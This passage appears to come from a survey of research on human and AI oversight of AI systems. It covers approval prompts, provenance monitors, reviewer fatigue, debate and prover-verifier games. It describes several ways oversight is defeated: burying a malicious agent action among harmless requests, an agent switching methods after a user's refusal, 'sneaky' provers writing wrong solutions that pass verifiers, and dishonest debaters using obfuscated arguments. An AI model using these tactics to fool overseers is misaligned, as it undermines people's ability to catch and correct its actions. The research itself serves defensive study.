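Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence was associated with a further fall in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so the difference could easily be zero. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface, so a one-sentence summary may be too short for the hardest cases.

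The even split between safe and unsafe requests may make the results look more useful than they would be in practice. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, then out of 10,000 requests, people using the best interface would refuse about 76 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 1,400 safe ones. Few users would put up with that. They would probably become more willing to approve, as people do in other searches for rare targets, and so miss more unsafe requests.

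Someone or something also has to work out what an action would do. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does instead of relying on the agent's description. When the agent writes a file, the monitor labels the file as possibly containing anything the agent used to make it. If report.csv came from a file of invoice rows, its label includes those rows and stays with it through later copies and edits. The monitor then compares the proposed action with the user's instruction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It uses "unknown" when the record is incomplete, rather than treating missing evidence as evidence of safety.

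In tests without human reviewers, the monitor raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative ones, but only 48 without its record of which files came from which. When the software automatically blocked violations and unknowns, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate runs, 100 of 120 instead of 104.

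This is a good argument for letting software stop the cases it can decide. It also shows a weakness in the best human interface, because a reviewer who trusts the consequence statement will be misled whenever the monitor is wrong. The statements in the user study were always correct. Hossain and colleagues say the next step should be to test whether people notice false ones. They also want every statement to link to the events behind it so that a reviewer can check it.

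### Can asking more often make things less safe?

It seems obvious that asking a person about more actions should catch more dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this could fail. In the simulation, a guard (a set of rules and an AI model) gives each of 125 actions a risk score, and a simulated reviewer sees every action that scores above a threshold. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity C, then gets worse by two percentage points with each further request until reaching a floor of 20%. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

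r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Suppose C is 25 and a dangerous action would be the 30th request if the guard asked only about suspicious actions. The reviewer would have a 90% chance of catching it. If the guard also asked about harmless actions, the same request might come 60th, and the chance would fall to 30%. Asking too little has its own cost, because dangerous actions with low scores then run without anyone seeing them. The safest setting is somewhere in between:

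| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard asked about 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it asked about 26%, the attack didn't start to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

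Turan acknowledges that the simulation is not evidence about real people. Its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody fitted the formula to human data. The set of actions is also unusual, since two-thirds of them needed approval or blocking. Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that people get worse with more prompts, but it also suggests that the simulated catch rates are far too high. The simulated reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions when completely exhausted, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% near the start of a session.

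### What a request should show, and how rarely it should appear

The best evidence on what an approval request should contain comes from Hossain and colleagues' study, where unsafe approvals fell from 55% with a short description to 32.5% with the full record. A request should therefore show the user's original instruction, the exact action and the earlier steps that affect what the action will do. Stating the combined consequence probably helps too, and there was no sign that this took more time than the full record. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether and how the user can undo the action. They base this on interviews and a survey in which people said reversibility mattered to them, but none of these studies tested whether showing it leads to better decisions.

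A refusal also needs to make clear what it rules out. One user interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on using another method. He couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with his refusals. The researchers suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A user who says "Don't open my password file" may want to keep the agent from getting the password at all, but the instruction doesn't rule out other ways of getting it.

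No study has found the right number of requests. Anthropic's results suggest that 50 in a session is too many. But in Yan's study, people who saw ten prompts did no better than people who saw 18, so cutting the number further may not help if people still don't recognize what's wrong. Good requests also take time to review, so they are practical only in small numbers. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' best interface, 100 requests would take 55 minutes and ten would take less than six.

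An agent can ask for approval less often if the user can undo its changes. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews all the changes together at the end, and gets a prompt during the work only when the agent tries to open something sensitive, such as a private key, because a leak can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it, with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage itself. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes if they spotted the problem in the final review.

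Irreversible actions are harder to deal with. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its own experiment gives little reason to think that a bare approval prompt would protect those systems. If the payment company's agent tries to send a refund, software can block it without asking anyone when that refund and any earlier ones would total more than the original charge. A person would then review only the refunds that need judgement, such as whether a customer's complaint justifies giving the money back, and would be shown the complaint and the company's policy.

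## Can a hard judgement be split into easy ones?

An employee at a payment company can decide in a few minutes whether a complaint justifies a refund, but nobody there can decide that quickly whether 2,000 lines of unfamiliar code are safe to install, and no single test settles the question. Decomposing the judgement into easier ones might solve this problem, because nobody would have to understand all the code.

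### A tree of small questions

In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a way to train AI models on questions that are too hard for people to answer. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI model and combines the copies' answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, a step that *Scalable Oversight* (Grey and Segerie, 2024) calls distillation. The improved model helps the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on algorithmic puzzles rather than on human judgements.

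The research organisation Ought (2020) studied a closely related idea, factored cognition, in which workers who each see only a small piece of a problem solve it together. Suppose the question is whether the new payment code could refund a customer twice. Someone splits it into three and gives each part to a different worker:

| Question | What the worker reads | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code ever send a refund request twice? | The code that contacts the bank | Yes, if the bank takes more than ten seconds to reply |
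| Does the bank ignore repeated requests? | The bank's manual | Yes, if they have the same reference number |
| Does every request have a reference number? | The code that writes the request | Yes |

All three answers are true, and whoever combines them may well conclude that the code is safe. But the code makes a new reference number every time it sends a request, so the bank treats a repeated request as a new refund and pays twice. The third worker saw the line that makes the number but had no reason to mention it, because they didn't know that the code ever repeats a request. The person combining the answers could have asked whether a repeated request keeps its number, but only if they already suspected that this mattered. Every worker did their check correctly, but none of the checks covered this fault.

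### Judges who saw one step of an argument

William Saunders and colleagues at Ought tested how well people judge an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and wrote an argument for the claim using subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review then rated single steps, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim, or whether the subclaims would support the main claim if they were true. The claim failed if any step seemed unlikely to hold.

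The analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no argument couldn't tell whether it was true. With the full arguments, and with settings chosen to make false acceptance rare, the method accepted only one false claim but also only ten true ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. The researchers picked those settings after seeing the data, and other reasonable settings gave 55% to 67%. Simpler arguments, with quotations but no subclaims, reached 65%, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra layer of splitting helped.

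Some of the mistakes came from lost context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers but referred to immature adults in their twenties. The evidence for this was scattered through the review (one character was a college graduate, for example), and the opposing expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation. In eight of the nine false acceptances the researchers examined, judges also failed to notice that evidence for part of a claim was missing.

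### Book summaries and mathematical steps

Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used decomposition to train a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. A person could judge any summary by comparing it with the passage or summaries it was made from, without reading the book. People who had read the books rated the final summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% got a 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% got a 5. Context is also a problem here, because someone judging a summary of chapter 2 can't know that a detail it leaves out will explain the murder in chapter 30.

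Splitting worked better for mathematics. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected about 800,000 human marks on individual steps in solutions written by a model. They used the marks to train a second model that estimates the chance that every step in a solution is correct. This model chose from 1,860 attempted solutions to each test problem and was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right. Written mathematics suits this method because most of what a marker needs to judge a step is written above it.

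Marking steps also shows whether a judge has found the real error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments measure only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. A judge can reject a bad solution for a bad reason, and that kind of success may not carry over to harder problems. To make it possible to measure whether judges find the real error, they collected flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, most with experts' notes on what is wrong. One set consists of arguments with the correct conclusion that a program is faulty but the wrong explanation of why.

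### Splitting with current models

Those experiments used models that are now several years old. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) ran a newer test in which Google's Gemini model split questions into parts for human raters. The questions included whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Gemini answered the parts it was confident about, and the raters could edit its answers and complete the rest.

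The majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, which are where an overseer is most useful, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with help. They also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans, 84.9% instead of 89.7%. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so the help may not have caused all of these differences. It also tested more than splitting, since on one set of questions Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts. The raters were mostly reviewing its answers, which made their errors more like its own.

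*Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) tested splitting on AI judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had an agreement score with experts of 0.340 when it answered 22 marking questions in one go, and 0.416 when it got them one at a time. Two stronger models gained little or nothing, because 22 questions weren't enough to overload them. This fits Zhang and colleagues' theory, in which splitting is worthwhile only if it makes each check much easier.

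### Debate

In all these methods somebody has to judge every part. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei instead proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers, with the judge settling only the step on which they end up disagreeing.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI system writes a large change, and a second says that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function line by line. The second then disputes what one line does, because that line relies on a library, which is code from elsewhere. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

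A debate can narrow down a disagreement quickly. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps. Each states what the result should be halfway through. If they agree, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. After 20 halvings they are arguing about a single step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect, and proves that a judge can settle even complex questions by inspecting very few.

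Irving and colleagues argued that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend whichever part the opponent attacks and a single exposed flaw is enough to refute the lie. They proved that if both sides play perfectly, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs reach. Their experiment used an image classifier as the judge and showed it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

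### What happens when the judge is a person or a language model

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, the wrong one half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters and advisers, and asked judges about a story that only the debaters and advisers could read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the mistakes in consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help.

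In both studies, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so even a short quotation gave the judge new information. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges chose between two statements before and after the debate. Other people heard from a single adviser instead.

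| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gains for people are statistically significant, but the individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their accuracy also started below 50%, so some of the gain could be a return towards chance. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite significant. Both AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left debate little room to help.

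People's existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. The benefit was largest for people who already held mainstream scientific views, which is a little discouraging because overseers with mistaken beliefs need the help more.

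Debate also gets less reliable as the gap between the debaters and the judge grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate did better than the other methods at the same gap in ability, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system got stronger.

### When nobody can find the false step

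In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on physics debates with human debaters and judges. They had found and fixed several ways to cheat. For example, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and decide later what it meant. To prevent this with AI debaters, they proposed saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy. But they couldn't fix what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step that neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

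Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can split the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

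A dishonest debater can use a more general method from logic to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, then claims first that A is true, and second that if A is true, F is true. Together these claims imply F, but exactly one of them is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. The debater can then split each claim in two again, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false, so an opponent who picks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

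The judge sees a long argument that one debater says is sound and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were sound and its critic were lying. Barnes and Christiano thought that someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments weren't short enough to stand out either. They wrote out two for comparison, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument complete. The judge often had to be 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

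This problem is worse when experts know things they can't easily explain. A physicist may feel from experience that an approach will go wrong, but that feeling won't persuade a judge who has never solved similar problems. Amplification has the same weakness. Someone can split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree may look just like a good one until somebody examines all of it.

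Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believed many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She splits that claim next, and this continues until a human judge can decide a claim directly.

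Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified version with one round, Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too low or too high. The judge then checks that claim. Alice gains the difference between the truth (1 or 0) and Bob's estimate if she is right, and loses it if she is wrong. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero, so Alice can expect to gain nothing from her argument, even though Bob doesn't know which claim is false.

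If all ten claims are true and Alice knows it, she says "too low" and gains 0.1 every time. But if her conclusion needs all ten claims, Bob can say that exactly one is false but that he can't tell which. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion, although each of his estimates is off by only 0.1. The full protocol therefore guarantees a useful reward for honest arguments only if they are stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't cause a large error about the whole.

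A number, ρ, measures stability. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. For an argument that needs all ten steps, ρ is 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step allows up to a 50% chance of a wrong conclusion. Now suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. A 5% chance of error in each study allows at most a 20% chance of a wrong conclusion.

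Stability also affects how many debates training needs. Developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates of d rounds each to get a useful signal. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10. If each round splits a claim into ten parts that must all be true, picking parts at random would also take about 100,000 debates, so the protocol would be no better than random choice when ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, and that debate could handle conclusions drawn from many pieces of evidence.

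The theorem needs several other assumptions. An honest Alice must know the answer to every smaller claim, and the human judge must be right about the last one. Bob may need more computing power than Alice, and the proven limit on how much more he needs grows very fast with the number of claims per round. For ten claims, one factor in that limit is 2³⁰, or about a billion. Irving added, when discussing the first version of the protocol, that Bob must know what Alice knows, so the argument fails if she is a stronger model or a very different one. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers average rewards, so individual debates can still end in a wrong verdict.

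The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to train Bob. To show that a good enough Bob exists, it improves his estimates step by step, but each step uses the true answers. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both players on reading-comprehension questions, using language models with one to eight billion parameters. Bob's estimates didn't steadily improve, Alice's rewards stayed near or below zero, and the smaller claims she produced often had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation. Their models were small and their debates shallow, and they never tested obfuscated arguments.

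Barnes praised the theory in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the first version, but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original problem was to tell a long, honest argument from a dishonest one that looks the same. If both are unstable, the new protocol rejects both. This prevents false acceptance at the price of false rejection, and nobody knows how many of the questions that matter have stable arguments. (The first version also had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers found and corrected. They are now co-authors.)

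### What splits well and what doesn't

Suppose an AI system writes a history of the payment company containing 60 names, dates and figures. A worker can check the sentence stating that the company opened its Lyon office in March 2011 against the lease, and nothing else in the history could change the answer. The text supplies the list of things to check, and each error is visible in one place. The question "Are the stated facts right?" therefore splits almost perfectly into easy checks, though they don't reveal whether the history leaves out an embarrassing lawsuit.

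The question "Does the reviewer like this film?" doesn't split into easier ones. Ought quotes a paragraph from a review of a film about a woman called Ruth, who meets a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. A worker who saw only the part about the truck would have no idea what the reviewer thought of the film, and one who saw only the bar scene might guess that it was depressing. Someone who reads the whole paragraph can tell that the reviewer is enjoying the film. Combining the workers' answers can't recover that opinion, because none of the pieces contained it.

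Much of the work that people most want to oversee is somewhere between the two. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers how to decide whether a new AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Part of that question is how relevant an experiment on a different model is, and experts may disagree about this as much as they do about the whole question. Splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge correctly than the original question, but it is not yet clear whether this is true for research of this kind. Even if it is, someone has to combine the answers, which is hard when their uncertainties are linked.

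## Can a stronger model make its own work easier to check?

When an overseer splits up a judgement, someone still has to write the questions and combine the answers. The stronger model could take on more of this work by writing answers that a weaker overseer can follow or by pointing out mistakes in an answer. Both approaches have worked in experiments, but people who get help from a model can also become more confident in a wrong answer.

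### The prover-verifier game

If developers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its answer, the model can earn the reward by writing clearly or by fooling the checker. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training the checker too. In the game, a prover sends a message to a weaker verifier, which answers a yes/no question. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", even when the correct answer is "no".

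In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could examine only part of the grid, so it depended on the prover for a position to examine. The prover learned to send the position of a blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the position of the patch that looked most like one. In the second case, the verifier examined the patch and answered "no".

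The researchers then froze the verifier and tried to fool it, both by continuing to train the prover and by searching directly for misleading messages. At least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were still correct. A verifier trained alongside a fully cooperative prover failed the same test completely, probably because it had learned to rely on the prover's message instead of examining the grid.

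The order in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies also matters. If the prover must choose first, any informative message will help the verifier answer "no" when that is correct, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues proved that the game has the intended solution if the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, to a method that allows for a prover doing its best to exploit it.

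### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to written solutions of grade-school maths problems. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to pretrain it. Each round of training had three steps:

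1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned the most for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned the most for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again with fresh copies of both models.

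A trick that fooled the verifier in one round was therefore less likely to work in the next. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The later solution uses the father's multiplier for Shawna, but its arithmetic is right, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

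The verifier could also have learned to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. In the first round, the two roles came to write so differently that a very small classifier could tell their solutions apart almost perfectly. By the last round, the classifier did little better than chance, so style no longer revealed which role had written a solution.

The relative size of the two models also mattered. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the relative sizes caused both problems, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. If a verifier can be too weak for this method, people might be too weak to check a much more capable model in the same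 way.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

To see whether people benefited as well, the researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions, half of them correct. Each person had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scrap paper. After leaving out four people who did no better than guessing, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

They also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions became longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less heavily optimised ones. With prover-verifier training, people got faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems.

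Training the prover to write readable solutions made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Someone who planned to accept every answer would be better off with the less readable model. Using the more readable one makes sense only if catching wrong answers is worth more than the correct answers it no longer produces.

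The evidence that sneaky solutions got harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The pilot also tested a simpler method that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, and found no significant improvement in people's judgements.

Kirchner and colleagues also needed the correct answer to every training problem. They hoped that a model trained to write clearly on problems with known answers would also write clearly on other problems, but they didn't test this.

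### A separate translator

One way to avoid the tax is to have one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, and Kim and Lee tried it in February 2026. They first trained a solver only to get correct answers. They then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the final answer. A sneaky translator, which had the correct answer, tried to write convincing solutions that reached a wrong answer.

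| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues' method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the single prover probably exaggerates the benefit, because the single prover's accuracy was 35 points below the solver's, a much larger gap than in the original experiment. Kim and Lee note that the single prover might have done better if it could have reasoned before writing its proof.

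Kim and Lee report that the translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check. Such a test matters because the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and a translator that keeps a wrong answer has to write a solution that leads to it. Tidying a bad solution could make the mistake easier or harder to spot.

### Pointing out one error at a time

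A model can also help by criticising an answer. Suppose an AI critic tells the payment overseer, "Line 212 makes a new reference number every time the code repeats a request, so the bank will pay the refund twice." The overseer can then read line 212 and look up how the bank treats reference numbers, instead of searching 2,000 lines for mistakes.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries. In one example, a story about a king ends by naming him as "Minecraft Steve", but the summary describes the setting only as a medieval kingdom. The model criticized the summary for not mentioning that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story.

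In the main experiment, people looked for faults in summaries of longer texts, either alone or with eight criticisms from a model. Some summaries contained a fault that another person had hidden. People found the hidden fault 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the criticisms, and took about as long either way.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. About the same share were valid with help (71%) as without it (73%), but people with help made more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Finding more hidden faults may justify the extra false alarms, but people with help still missed more than half of the faults.

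The models also seemed better at judging whether a summary had a fault than at explaining what the fault was, and this gap didn't clearly narrow in larger models. A critic may therefore have information suggesting that something is wrong even when it raises no objection. Developers can ask for a score as well as a written criticism, but the overseer can't tell from a low score where to look.

### CriticGPT

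*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI later trained to criticize computer code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. They then rated criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a criticism had found a real problem or merely sounded good.

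One of the paper's examples is a program that should open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The program checks whether a file's full path starts with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. The overseer can test this with a single path, "/safedir2/secret", which starts with "/safedir" but is in a different folder.

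CriticGPT caught substantially more of the added bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think some people could beat CriticGPT, and they note that the reviewers sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

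The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer criticisms were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include invented or trivial ones. To control this, the researchers generated many criticisms of the same code and picked the one with the highest value of

quality score + b × number of passages criticised,

where b is a bonus they could adjust. A larger b favours longer criticisms, which find more real bugs and raise more false alarms. OpenAI faced the same choice with Trębacz and colleagues' later code reviewer.

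People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. This suggests that people helped most by rejecting false criticisms, which is easier than finding the bugs that CriticGPT missed.

Critics may also have trouble proving that subtly wrong work is wrong. Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that language models often failed to refute subtly incorrect programs, even for problems they could solve themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a model that can write a correct program may still not be able to find an input that makes someone else's incorrect program fail.

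### Help that didn't help

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether simple aids improve people's judgement when they know that a model is usually right. This is realistic, since overseers often know a system's track record. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose the right one 75% of the time.

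In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read an answer by GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, then researched the question online, usually for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

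| What people used | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 69% |
| Chat and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Model's answer and online research | 74% |
| Model's answer, online research and suggested questions | 73% |
| Online research without an AI answer (10 people) | 73% |

No group beat the 75% that people would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Neither aid significantly improved overall accuracy, and among the first 67 freelancers, those with suggested questions did slightly worse than those without. The questions may have been poor, since experts judged only about 40% of them likely to help. The ten people without an AI answer are too few for a firm comparison, but two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment.

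When the model was wrong, which is the case that matters most to an overseer, people who had read arguments for both answers were more accurate than those who had only chatted with the model. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so another study needs to confirm the result. Overall, though, people who saw both arguments gave less accurate probabilities, probably because confidently trusting a model that is right three times out of four works fairly well on average.

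People in the preliminary experiment overcame a wrong answer from the model in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or did both. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it won't catch a model that is consistently wrong.

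### Why research can strengthen a wrong belief

In the main experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened among freelancers who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Some increases in confidence are reasonable. Suppose an answer contains ten claims. If the answer is right, all ten are true, and if it is wrong, exactly one is false. Someone who is 75% confident in the answer checks three claims at random. If the answer is wrong, they have a 70% chance of seeing only true claims, and should then be about 81% confident. In the other 30% of cases, they find the false claim and their confidence drops to zero. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57%.

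In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone might confirm several minor claims in GPT-4's answer and treat this as support for its conclusion. Alternatively, online sources may be confusing or misleading on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Having a larger group do the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer would help distinguish between the two explanations.

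The published version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns against drawing broad conclusions from the lack of overall benefit. The study tested only simple aids, so its results provide little evidence about methods such as longer debates.

### Looking again at an early success

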